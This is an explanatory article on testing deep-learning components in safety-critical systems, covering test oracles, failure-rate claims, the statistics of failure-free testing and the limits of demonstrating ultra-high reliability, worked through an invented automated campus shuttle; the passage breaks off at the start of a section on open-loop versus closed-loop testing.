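# Testing deep-learning components in safety-critical systems: test oracles, failure rates and the limits of statistical guarantees

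## What testing assumed before neural networks, and what changes

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether it behaves as it should. Engineers have long relied on it for safety-critical systems, whose failure can injure or kill people. Many of these systems now contain deep neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. A driverless vehicle, for example, may use a network to detect pedestrians in camera images. Such a network will make some errors however long its developers work on it, and for many of its inputs nobody has written down the right answer. Testers therefore have to estimate how often the whole system will fail in real use, and how confident they can be in that estimate.

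### The classical cycle

In classical testing, a tester picks an input, runs the program on it and compares the result with the requirements. For example, software that controls a train's doors may have a written requirement that the doors stay locked above 5 km/h. The tester sets the speed to 6 km/h and presses the button, and the doors open. A programmer reads the code, finds 50 where the limit should be 5, and corrects it. The tester then reruns all the tests in case the correction has broken something else.

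The open doors are a failure, which is system behaviour that breaks a stated requirement. The wrong number is a fault, the defect that causes failures. The test oracle is whatever determines that open doors are unacceptable, here a line in the requirements and a person able to read it. Francel and Rugaber's *Symptom Based Error Detection* traces the fault in the code to a mistake in the programmer's thinking. Debugging starts from the failure and works back to the fault and then the mistake.

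*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, collects 694 publications on the subject from 1978 to 2012 and traces the word "oracle" in software testing to Howden's *Theoretical and Empirical Studies of Program Testing* (1978). It defines a test oracle as a partial function *D* that takes a record of the tester's actions and the system's responses, and returns true (acceptable) or false. The function is partial because an oracle may have no verdict on some behaviour. The paper also defines an ideal oracle *G*, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer but is available only in trivial cases. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, *D(a) ⇒ G(a)*, and complete if it accepts everything that is right, *G(a) ⇒ D(a)*. For a safety claim, an unsound oracle is more dangerous than an incomplete one because the failures it accepts are not counted.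 Machine-learning engineers use "ground truth" in a weaker sense, to mean the answer they take as correct for an input. That answer is usually a label from a person, who may be wrong.

Some programs have no practical oracle. Elaine Weyuker discussed them in 1982 in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*. A long scientific calculation is a typical example, because there would be little reason to run the program if anyone already knew the answer. One workaround is a pseudo-oracle, a second program written separately for the same job. A disagreement between the two suggests a fault in at least one of them. Another is metamorphic testing, which checks how outputs change when a tester alters the input in a known way. Barr and colleagues observe that when no such method is good enough, the last resort is for a person to judge the output.

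The purpose of testing is dependability. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define this as the ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust. Their second definition, which is easier to check, is the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. The attributes of dependability include reliability, which is continuity of correct service, and safety, which is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings. These can conflict, since a bus that never leaves the depot is very safe but provides no service.

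Developers of safety-critical software have traditionally derived tests from every written requirement and measured code coverage, the share of the program's statements or branches that the tests execute. The requirements supply the oracle. Coverage reveals code that no test has executed, which may mean that a test is missing or that the code serves no requirement. Neither passing the tests nor covering all the code proves the program correct, because the same line can handle one input properly and another badly. Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. An engineer can still read a branch of hand-written code and argue from the cases tested to the neighbouring cases that the same branch handles, but most of that argument does not carry over to a neural network.

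### How training produces behaviour

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights, often many millions of them. In a pedestrian detector, the first layer multiplies an image's pixel values by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. Each later layer does the same to the previous layer's results, using its own weights. The last layer might produce a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of a person. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the detector reports a pedestrian.

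Nobody sets the weights by hand. Developers collect images *x₁ … xₙ* with labels *y₁ … yₙ*, start from random weights *w*, and choose a loss, a number that grows as the network's output *f(xᵢ; w)* departs from the label. Training is the search for weights that make the average loss small:

L(w) = (1/n) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

At each step, the training program draws a small random batch of images, calculates how the loss on that batch would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The update is *w ← w − η∇L*, where *∇L* is the gradient estimated from the batch and *η* is the step size, or learning rate. Developers choose the learning rate, the number of layers and the length of training, among other settings. After many thousands of steps, they stop training and measure accuracy on a test set of labelled images that they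 kept out of training.

The loss is an average over the training images, so a step that lowers it can make the output worse on particular images. If few of the images show people in wheelchairs, errors on them barely affect the average, and training does little to correct those errors. Training also starts from random weights and uses the images in random order, so two runs of the same code on the same data will usually produce different networks. These networks may be about equally accurate overall but make errors on different images.

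Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) point out in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* that a network whose code is correct can still deviate from the behaviour its developers expect, because they misconfigured a learning parameter or trained it on an unbalanced set of examples. The researchers catalogued faults from public code repositories and programmers' forums, where people mostly report code-level problems, so they supplemented the catalogue with 20 interviews.

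Code coverage measures very little when the software is a neural network. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) contrasts ordinary software, whose logic lies in its control flow (the branches a program takes), with neural networks, whose output depends on their weights. The code that runs a network performs much the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a test with one photograph can execute nearly all of the code while the tester learns almost nothing about how the network will handle the next photograph.

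Requirements for machine-learned components are also hard to write down. Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, compares a function that computes tax deductions, whose description can point to a section of the tax code, with one that returns the text spoken in an audio file. The second function's purpose fits in a line, but nobody can write down which sounds should map to which words, which is why developers use machine learning for it. Kästner concludes that developers evaluate whether such a component works well enough, on average or within a particular system, instead of whether it is correct, and that the rest of the system must tolerate some wrong answers. This departs less from earlier practice than it may seem to, because, as Kästner notes, complete formal specifications are rare for ordinary software too, and engineers have long built safe systems out of unreliable parts.

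### One misclassified image

Suppose a detector reports no pedestrian in a photograph of a person crouching beside a bicycle at dusk. This may or may not be a bug. A preprocessing routine may have swapped the colour channels, which would be a fault in the code, much like the wrong number in the train doors. The training images may have included almost no crouching people, or a labeller may have marked similar figures as luggage. Training may have stopped too early, or the learning rate may have been too high. There may also be no specific fault, and the picture may be one of the few that any detector of this kind gets wrong.

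Published definitions disagree on whether a single wrong output is a bug. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* holds that a wrong classification does not necessarily indicate a bug, since no learned model can guarantee 100% accuracy. *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2023) counts any difference between a component's existing and required behaviour as a bug. Under the second definition, the answer depends on the requirement. If a detector must find every person, a photograph in which it misses someone reveals a bug, and every detector has such bugs, because no amount of repair will remove them all. If it must find 99.9% of people, no single photograph can show a breach, because the requirement concerns a proportion.

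If a detector misses a person crouching by a bicycle, developers can add fifty pictures of crouching people and retrain it, and it may then detect that person. But retraining can change every weight in the network, so the detector may now fail on a picture it used to get right. Even in hand-written code, a fault is harder to define than the textbook cycle of testing and fixing suggests. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, noted that programmers in practice identify a fault by the change that removed it, although countless other changes would have had the same effect. Two teams debugging the same program might therefore list different faults. Frankl and colleagues instead worked with failure regions, which are sets of inputs on which the program fails until a given change corrects it. They assumed that a fix introduces no new failures,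 which they knew was doubtful for ordinary code and is even more doubtful for a retrained network.

A misprediction is a single wrong output of the network. It becomes a failure only if the whole system then breaks a requirement, and often it does not. For example, a detector may miss a person in one camera image but find them in the next, a fraction of a second later, so that the vehicle still brakes in time. Avižienis and colleagues observed that many internal errors in computer systems likewise never reach the outside of the system. A fault is a defect that causes failures, and in a learned component it may lie in the data, the architecture, the training settings or the code.

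### Finding faults and measuring reliability

Testing has always been used both to find bugs and to evaluate reliability. Bertolino and Strigini, in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* (1996), call the first role obvious and the second less so, and they remark that the way testers get from a finite series of tests to a belief about future reliability is often arbitrary. Frankl and colleagues call testing for the first purpose debug testing and testing for the second operational testing. In debug testing, testers choose inputs that they suspect will make the program fail. In operational testing, they run the program on inputs with the same frequencies as in real use and see whether it fails.

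Those frequencies are the operational profile. Musa's *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (1993) describes the profile as a quantitative characterisation of how people will use a system. The University of Washington course notes *Operational profiles* define it as a probability distribution over the entire input space, covering the software's whole lifetime.

The testing method that finds more faults can improve reliability less. Suppose debug testing finds ten faults, each of which causes a failure on one input in a million, while operational testing finds a single fault that causes a failure on one input in a thousand. Repairing all ten lowers the chance of failure by 0.00001, provided they affect different inputs. Repairing the one lowers it by 0.001, a hundred times as much. Frankl and colleagues therefore judged a testing method by delivered reliability, the reliability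 of the program after developers have repaired the faults that testing revealed. In their models, each kind of testing delivers the more reliable program in some cases. Debug testing does well when testers guess correctly where failures lie, and operational testing depends on a profile that matches real use. Only operational testing also provides an estimate of the reliability achieved.

For a long time most of the industry could leave this debate to specialists. In the 1990s only a small minority of organisations tested by simulating normal operation, and Frankl and colleagues report that experienced developers of flight-control software were "profoundly disturbed" by the suggestion that they give up debug testing. Measurement is harder to avoid with a neural network, because its mispredictions are endless and a developer needs some way to tell which ones matter.

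### Tonella's keynote

Paolo Tonella, a software testing researcher at the Università della Svizzera italiana in Lugano, drew that conclusion in a keynote at the International Conference on Software Engineering in Melbourne on 19 May 2023. In *The Road Toward Dependable AI Based Systems*, Tonella (2023) set out to revise the fundamentals of testing and redefine its overall goal, taking a statistical view of what developers can promise about dependability. The revision covered faults, test inputs and oracles, and added runtime supervision to handle unexpected conditions after release.

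A year earlier, in *Misconceptions in deep learning testing*, Tonella (2022) had asked a conference of testing researchers six questions: what should count as a bug, which test inputs are valid, whether deep-learning components behave deterministically, when a test has detected a fault, when it has killed a mutant, and how to tell one failure from another.

A program can generate millions of test images, but many of them will be images that no camera could take, and a wrong output on those has no bearing on how the system performs on the road. A network with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same image, apart from small numerical effects, but training it again produces a different network. The ICSE workshop *DeepTest 2023* called standard notions of software quality and reliability irrelevant to learned systems, partly because of their non-determinism. That goes too far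 for reliability, because the frequency of failure in use is still meaningful when individual outputs are unpredictable.

A mutant is a copy of a model that testers deliberately make worse to check whether their tests detect the change. The tests "kill" the mutant when their results differ between it and the original. Random training complicates this because two ordinary training runs also produce different models. One changed output is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, and a fair comparison requires training both versions several times. Unique failures are also hard to define, since a thousand nearly identical video frames of the same missed cyclist could count as a thousand failures or as one. Tonella warned that such definitions strongly affect conclusions about which testing techniques work.

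The 2023 keynote replaced the goal of correctness on a test set with that of repairing faults to increase reliability measured in real use. This is close to the 1998 idea of delivered reliability, except that the measurement now takes place in the field. By this measure, a retrained detector is worse if it gets fifty more rare images right but now fails in one common situation, even though its score improves on a test set full of rare images.

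The new goal is also harder to test for, because reliability in production can be measured only after release, when failures affect people. No one can run a self-driving car through every context it will meet, and this limit was the starting point for Tonella's research project PRECRIME (*Self-assessment Oracles for Anticipatory Testing*). Before release, testers can predict the system's reliability with a stated margin of uncertainty, then check the prediction against later experience.

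### An invented shuttle

A hypothetical low-speed automated shuttle carries passengers around a campus. A neural network looks for pedestrians in the shuttle's camera images, and the emergency brake is triggered when it detects one in the shuttle's path. The operator wants to claim, with 95% confidence, fewer than 1 braking failure per 10,000 encounters with a person in the shuttle's path. Each encounter is a demand, an occasion on which the system must act correctly. The claim limits the probability of failure per demand, which is the chance that the system fails on a demand drawn at random from real use.

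The claim holds only for the shuttle's operational design domain, the conditions in which its designers intend it to work. This shuttle is designed for paved campus roads at up to 20 km/h, by day or night, in dry weather or rain, but not in snow. The domain defines which encounters can occur, and the operational profile gives their frequencies. Suppose that braking fails once in 100,000 encounters by day and once in 2,000 after dark. If 5% of encounters happen after dark, the overall probability of failure is 0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.0005 = 0.0000345, or about 1 in 29,000, which is well within the target. On a campus with evening classes, where 20% of encounters happen after dark, the probability for the same shuttle and detector is 0.000108, or about 1 in 9,300, which misses the target.

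The shuttle team would first calculate how many encounters its tests must include to support the claim. It would then define which events count as braking failures and find oracles for situations where the correct response isn't readily available. To measure the failure rate, it would sample inputs in proportion to real use. It would also search deliberately for failures to guide repairs, and simulate encounters too rare or too dangerous to stage. Mathematical proofs can cover some properties of the network, and a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the network during use, can stop the shuttle in situations the detector can't handle reliably. Once the shuttle carries passengers, the team can check its original estimate against operating records. The regulator will want a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the shuttle is acceptably safe for this use.

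## Stating the claim as a failure rate and calculating the testing it needs

A failure-rate claim that tests can support has five parts: an event to count, a unit of exposure, the conditions of use, an upper bound and a confidence level. For the invented shuttle, the claim is that braking failures occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters under the campus's operational profile, with 95% confidence. If any part is missing, people can dispute whether the results support the claim. For example, without a unit of exposure, "fewer than 1 failure in 10,000" could refer to encounters, camera images or hours of driving, which would need very different amounts of testing.

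### Choosing the unit of exposure

The right unit for measuring failures depends on how the danger arises. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, recommended a probability of failure per demand for protection systems that act only when something else becomes unsafe, such as a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system. For a system that continuously controls a dangerous process, they recommended a rate of failures over time. They thought a rate per flight might suit aircraft flight controls better than a rate per hour, because safety-related failures are most likely at take-off and landing.

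Like the reactor shutdown, the shuttle's emergency brake is needed only occasionally, when someone is in the way. Suppose the shuttle has four such encounters an hour during term and one an hour in summer. A brake that fails once in 10,000 encounters will fail about once in 2,500 hours during term and once in 10,000 hours in summer. If the team tested in summer and stated its result per hour, the brake would look four times as reliable as it would if tested during term. A rate per mile also depends on how often encounters occur.

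A rate per hour or per mile is better for failures that can happen without any demand. For example, the shuttle might brake hard on an empty road and throw a standing passenger to the floor. The team would need a separate claim about that failure, per hour or per kilometre. A rate per mile can also be compared with the per-mile accident rates that governments publish for human drivers.

Developers of automated vehicles often test by scenario, a described traffic situation that unfolds over time. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, define the probability of failure per scenario as

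θ = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx

where *I(x)* is 1 if the vehicle fails in scenario *x* and 0 if it does not, and *Op(x)* is the operational profile. Testers can stage a rare scenario instead of waiting for it on the road, but they need to know *Op* before they can turn the results into a failure rate.

Zhao and colleagues allow a demand to be a trip, a mission or a scenario, as long as the statistical assumptions hold for that unit. The usual assumptions are that demands are independent and come from the same distribution. Single camera images are not independent, because a detector that misses a person in one image will probably miss them in the next. At 30 images per second, treating each image as a demand would count a five-second encounter as 150 independent demands.

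### Where the upper bound comes from

Targets usually start from a level of harm that people already accept. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) analyses ISO 21448, the international standard for hazards that arise when a driving system's sensors or algorithms cannot cope with a situation, even though nothing has malfunctioned. Under the standard, developers can justify a limit on risk by arguing that the system prevents more harm than it causes, that it is at least as safe as comparable systems already in use, or that reducing the risk further would not be reasonably practicable. They must also take account of any relevant legislation.

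The standard's worked example concerns an emergency braking system that brakes for no reason and may cause a rear-end collision. Its rate of unintended braking must not exceed the rate at which human drivers have rear-end collisions, which developers work out from traffic statistics by dividing the distance driven in a year by the number of such collisions. Betschinske and colleagues call this benchmark conservative, because many unintended stops harm nobody. A developer can take that into account by working back from harm to behaviour:

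acceptable rate of the behaviour = acceptable rate of harm / probability that the behaviour leads to harm

The standard splits that probability into three factors: the chance that someone is exposed to danger when the behaviour occurs, the chance that nobody can then control the situation, and the chance that the outcome is severe.

The shuttle's target could be derived this way. Suppose the campus accepts at most 1 injury per million encounters, and 1 braking failure in 100 injures someone, because the shuttle is slow and most people step aside. The acceptable rate of braking failures is then 0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000 encounters. But the figure of 1 in 100 needs evidence too. If 1 braking failure in 20 causes an injury, a shuttle that just meets its braking target will injure people five times as often as the campus accepts.

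### Counting failure-free tests

Let *p* be the highest failure probability that the claim allows, here 0.0001. A shuttle exactly at this limit gets through one encounter without failing with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* independent encounters with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The team wants a run long enough that a shuttle this bad would rarely complete it. If it accepts a 5% chance of being fooled, written *α* = 0.05, it needs

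(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α, and therefore n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

For the shuttle, this gives 29,956 encounters without a braking failure. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so *n* is roughly 3/*p*, or 30,000 encounters. At 99% confidence, *n* is roughly 4.6/*p*, or 46,000 encounters.

The same numbers appear in IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the standard's table of how much operating history existing software needs for each safety level. For the level whose strictest value is 1 failure in 10,000 demands, the software needs 30,000 failure-free demands for 95% confidence and 46,000 for 99%.

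The test would be expensive but possible. At four encounters an hour and twelve hours a day, one shuttle would need about 624 days to complete it, and ten shuttles would need about nine weeks.

A good shuttle may still have a failure during the test, so the team can choose a plan that allows for some. With *k* failures allowed, *n* must be large enough that a shuttle at the limit would have *k* or fewer failures no more than 5% of the time:

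Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ α

where *C(n, i)* is the number of ways to choose *i* encounters out of *n*. Allowing one failure raises the requirement to about 47,400 encounters, and allowing two raises it to about 63,000. The longer plans are just as strict with a shuttle at the limit, and kinder to a better one:

| Failures allowed | Encounters needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 | If it is 1 in 29,000 | If it is 1 in 100,000 |
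|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 5% | 36% | 74% |
| 1 | about 47,400 | 5% | 51% | 92% |
| 2 | about 63,000 | 5% | 63% | 97% |

As calculated earlier, the shuttle has a failure rate of 1 in 29,000 on a campus where 5% of encounters happen after dark. That rate comfortably meets the target, but the shuttle would still fail the shortest test almost two times out of three. To reliably pass a test that allows no failures, a system needs a failure rate many times lower than the one claimed.

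### What 95% confidence means

The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures in that amount of testing would be at most 5% (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). This is easy to confuse with a 95% probability that the system meets its target.

Suppose 100 shuttle designs take the failure-free test. Eighty of them fail slightly more often than once in 10,000 encounters, and twenty fail once in 100,000. About 4 of the eighty will pass by luck, along with about 15 of the twenty. Roughly a fifth of the 19 designs that pass therefore do not meet the target, although each has passed at 95% confidence. If none of the 100 designs had met the target, the same would be true of every design that passed.

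To state the probability that a particular system is good enough, an assessor needs some opinion of it before the test. Bayesian methods incorporate that opinion, and they can reduce the testing required when there are sound reasons for a favourable one. Littlewood and Strigini also prefer these methods because they find the classical meaning of confidence contrived, as it refers to a set of experiments that nobody carried out.

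The confidence level also doesn't account for doubts about the test itself. The formula assumes that the test encounters match real use, that the person or system judging them notices every failure, and that the shuttle on the road is the same as the one tested. If 20% of real encounters happen after dark but only 5% of the test encounters did, the 95% confidence applies only to a campus with the test's mix of day and night encounters.

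### Why the plan must come first

The team has to choose the number of encounters and the number of allowed failures before it starts. Suppose it plans for 29,956 encounters with no failures, sees one, and extends the test to 47,400, the number for a plan that allows one. A shuttle whose failure rate is exactly at the limit now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. If the team extends again to 63,000 after a second failure, the chance reaches 9.4%. The team would still report 95% confidence, but the actual confidence would be below 91%. Betschinske and colleagues rule out such extensions under the ordinary significance test for the same reason. Sequential tests allow interim decisions, but the team must also set their stopping rules at the start.

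Repairs cause a bigger problem, because the natural response to a failure is to fix its cause and carry on counting. Daniels and Tudor compare a program that runs for 10,000 hours without a failure with one that fails ten times in 10,000 hours and has each defect fixed. Neither has a known defect at the end, but the second will probably reveal new ones. They conclude that any failure restarts the count. This is too strict if the plan allowed for failures from the outset and nobody changes the software, but after a change, the earlier encounters are evidence about a different program.

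Littlewood and Strigini explain that a safety assessor cannot assume a repair worked, because there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. The only way they saw to rule this out was a long run in which the fix causes no failure. Since retraining can change every weight, the count of failure-free operation restarts at zero whenever the shuttle team retrains the detector after a miss.

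Repeated attempts also weaken the protection that a single test offers. If a team tests ten versions in turn, each with a failure rate exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A regulator who sees only the successful test cannot know about the earlier attempts, so the record should include every version that failed.

### Dividing the target among components

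A braking failure can start in the detector, in the software that decides when to brake, or in the brakes. If a failure in any one is enough to stop the shuttle from braking, the probability of a braking failure is at most the sum of the three failure probabilities. The team might allow 0.00007 for the detector, 0.00002 for the decision software and 0.00001 for the brakes, which add up to 0.0001. The detector's 0.00007 is the allowed probability that its mispredictions prevent braking in an encounter, not the probability that it mispredicts a single image.

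Dividing the target this way requires more testing. By the 3/*p* rule, the detector needs about 43,000 failure-free encounters and the brakes need 300,000 failure-free applications. This may still be worthwhile, because brakes are much easier to test on a rig than a whole shuttle is on a road. The risks of accepting a false claim also add up. Three separate claims at 95% confidence support a joint claim at only 85%, and to keep 95% overall, each claim needs about 98.3% confidence. Betschinske and colleagues describe the same addition in ISO 21448, which lets developers estimate how often a triggering situation arises separately from how often the system mishandles it.

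Redundant sensors can greatly reduce the testing needed if they fail independently. Suppose a camera and a laser scanner each miss 1 person in 100. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters, and the team could check each sensor with a few hundred encounters. But fog or an unusual posture may make both sensors miss the same person. If the scanner also misses a tenth of the people the camera misses, the combined rate is 1 in 1,000, ten times the target. Testing each sensor with a few hundred encounters would not reveal the problem.

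### From encounters to miles

When the unit is distance, the calculation is almost the same. Let *A* be the acceptable number of events per kilometre. If events occur independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of driving *τ* kilometres without one is e^(−*Aτ*). Setting this equal to *α* gives the rule in ISO 21448:

τ = −ln(α) / A

Showing with 95% confidence that the event rate is no higher than one per million kilometres requires about 3 million kilometres of driving without an event. Betschinske and colleagues note that this calculation is valid only if the test routes sufficiently cover the hazardous situations, known and unknown, that the system will meet in use.

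In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers in the United States. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles on American roads. Kalra and Paddock treated each mile as a trial that either contains a failure or does not, and used the formula for failure-free tests. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than the human one. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet, then 55 vehicles, had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously by 2015.

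A fleet as good as human drivers, or slightly better, would be unlikely to complete that test. If its fatality rate were 20% below the human rate, it would average about 2.4 deaths in 275 million miles, and its chance of having none would be about 9%. Kalra and Paddock therefore calculated how far the cars must drive if deaths do occur. A test of about 5 billion miles would have only a 50% chance of showing that the 20% improvement is statistically significant. Raising that chance, known as the power of the test, to 80% takes about 11 billion miles. For an improvement of 5%, the distance is 215 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars nearly 10,000 years.

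| Miles needed at 95% confidence (time for 100 cars) | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| To estimate a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
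| To show a rate 20% below the human one, with 80% power | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a system safety mailing list, proposed counting crashes instead of deaths. He argued that driverless cars will still have seat belts and airbags, which will still stop many crashes from becoming fatal. Reading from RAND's graph, he put the requirement at about 1 million miles, which a hundred cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each. This answers the practical objection if the cars have no crashes and the same share of crashes is fatal as with human drivers. However, an automated car might have far fewer minor crashes but sometimes fail to see a pedestrian at full speed, so it could have a low crash rate and still have a high fatality rate.

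Kalra and Paddock describe their figures as optimistic. They treated the human rate as an exact number, although drivers do not report every crash and the fatality rate had fallen from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles since 1994. The model also assumes that the rate stays constant and that what happens in one mile does not affect the next. Zhao and colleagues point out that developers update their vehicles during road testing and move them to new places, and either change can alter the rate. Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles by 2020, so distance alone is less of an obstacle than it was, but many of the miles in any such total were driven with older versions of the software.

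### Rates near one in a billion per hour

Civil aviation has much stricter targets than these. The most familiar is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per flight hour, or one in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini considered this target reasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a working life of 30 years has about a 10% chance of even one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But under the 3/*p* rule, demonstrating that rate takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years for a single copy of the system.

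Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that nobody could validate such a rate before a system had been in use for a very long time. They gave a Bayesian version of the calculation for an observer who starts with no opinion about the system. After *t₀* hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another *t* hours is *t₀*/(*t₀* + *t*). A thousand hours without a failure therefore give an even chance of surviving another thousand, and an even chance of surviving a billion more hours requires a billion hours without a failure first.

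Butler and Finelli at NASA reached the same conclusion in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, or an average of one failure in 10 billion hours. At that rate, waiting for the first failure would take over a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They noted that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

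Both papers then looked at ways to avoid so much testing, such as extrapolating from the improvement that debugging brings. Littlewood and Strigini examined failure data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, its estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time, but this required total testing time to grow from 6,380 to 74,364 units. Faults that cause frequent failures appear early, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves reliability less. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to the first six bugs removed from an experimental program. If the trend held, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

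Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If three versions each failed once in a million runs, and failed independently, the vote would go wrong only about three times in a trillion runs. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that separate programmers tend to get the same inputs wrong because some inputs are harder than others. Butler and Finelli add that testing cannot establish independence at the level required. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would most likely show no joint failure.

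A developer's good record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a method has produced *n* systems that all met the target, an observer who began with no opinion should give the next one a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of meeting it. After ten successes this is 11/12, so the new system still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. Littlewood and Strigini thought combining such a record with a long failure-free test would raise confidence, but by much less than the several orders of magnitude required.

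The argument depends on treating software failures as random, which Daniels and Tudor reject because a program that fails on an input will always fail again in exactly the same circumstances. They describe a counter that runs correctly 65,535 times and then wraps around to zero, so that the next run fails. Software that mishandles 29 February could run from March 2016 to the end of February 2020, more than 35,000 hours, with no sign of trouble. The usual answer is that the inputs are random, since nobody knows when the program will next receive one it gets wrong. This works well for a detector that encounters many different pedestrians, but poorly for a counter or a calendar. The objection means that a failure-free run can be weaker evidence than the formula implies, which does not justify less testing. The shuttle's tests should therefore include long periods without a restart.

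A stronger reply is that tests can run faster than real operation. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received only one input a day, and testing each input took a tenth of a second, testing time would fall from over a million years to 1.3 years. They set this aside because flight controls process about ten inputs a second, which leaves little room to speed up the tests. Computing has since become much cheaper. Showing a failure rate of one in a billion encounters would take 3 billion simulated encounters, and at ten seconds each, 10,000 computers could finish them in about five weeks. Importance sampling, which concentrates on the situations most likely to cause a failure, can reduce the number of encounters needed. However, a simulation can only count the failures it can reproduce.

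Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard. Some critics took the 1993 papers to mean that testing could never support a useful number. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, although others had often credited them with figures of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can pay for. They still held that some requirements lay beyond it, such as the one for a proposed British nuclear reactor, whose protection system had to fail no more than once in a billion demands. That was a hundred times stricter than the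 requirement for Sizewell B twenty years before.

Engineers can also avoid the problem by designing a system so that no single program has to be that reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft British nuclear guidance from 1991 under which assessors could never assume a failure probability lower than 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further reliability. The shuttle's target of 10⁻⁴ is exactly the lowest probability those assessors would accept for one piece of software, and about 30,000 encounters are enough to test it.

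Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that fast simulation had made very long tests feasible. By then, the main doubts were about the equipment that runs the tests and the oracle used to determine whether they pass. The shuttle's shortest plan allows no braking failures in 29,956 encounters, so if the oracle misses a single failure, a test that should fail can be recorded as a pass.

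## Deciding what counts as a failure of the whole system

The claim about the shuttle sets a limit on how often braking fails, so the team has to define a braking failure before it can count any. The detector's errors on labelled images are a poor guide to whether the shuttle stops in time, although they would be the easiest thing to count.

### Why image accuracy is the wrong measure

At 20 km/h, the invented shuttle covers 5.6 metres a second. Suppose a person standing in the road comes into view 20 metres ahead, and the shuttle needs 9 metres to stop safely. At 30 images per second, the camera takes about 59 images before the shuttle has to react. If one detection is enough to trigger the brake, the detector can miss the person in 58 of them and the shuttle will still stop in time.

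Suppose two detectors each face 100 such encounters. The first misses the person in 5% of images, scattered at random, and the shuttle stops every time. The second misses the person in only 1% of images, but those images all come from one encounter with someone in a dark coat, whom it never detects. The second detector is more accurate per image, but it lets the shuttle hit someone.

Errors too small to matter on any single image can also add up. When a network steers a car, a slightly wrong angle moves the car to one side, the next image comes from the new position, and the network may make the same error again. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019) describes a run in which the steering error stayed below 1°, yet the car strayed more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane. A car heading 1° off course at 30 km/h drifts about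 15 centimetres a second, so it would get that far in about ten seconds. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) rejects average prediction error as a guide to driving performance because testers cannot trace how small individual errors add up to a failure.

### Recorded images against closed-loop driving

In an offline or open-loop test, a network processes recorded images and testers compare its outputs with labels. In an online or closed-loop test, the network's outputs control a real or simulated vehicle, and so affect the images the camera records next.

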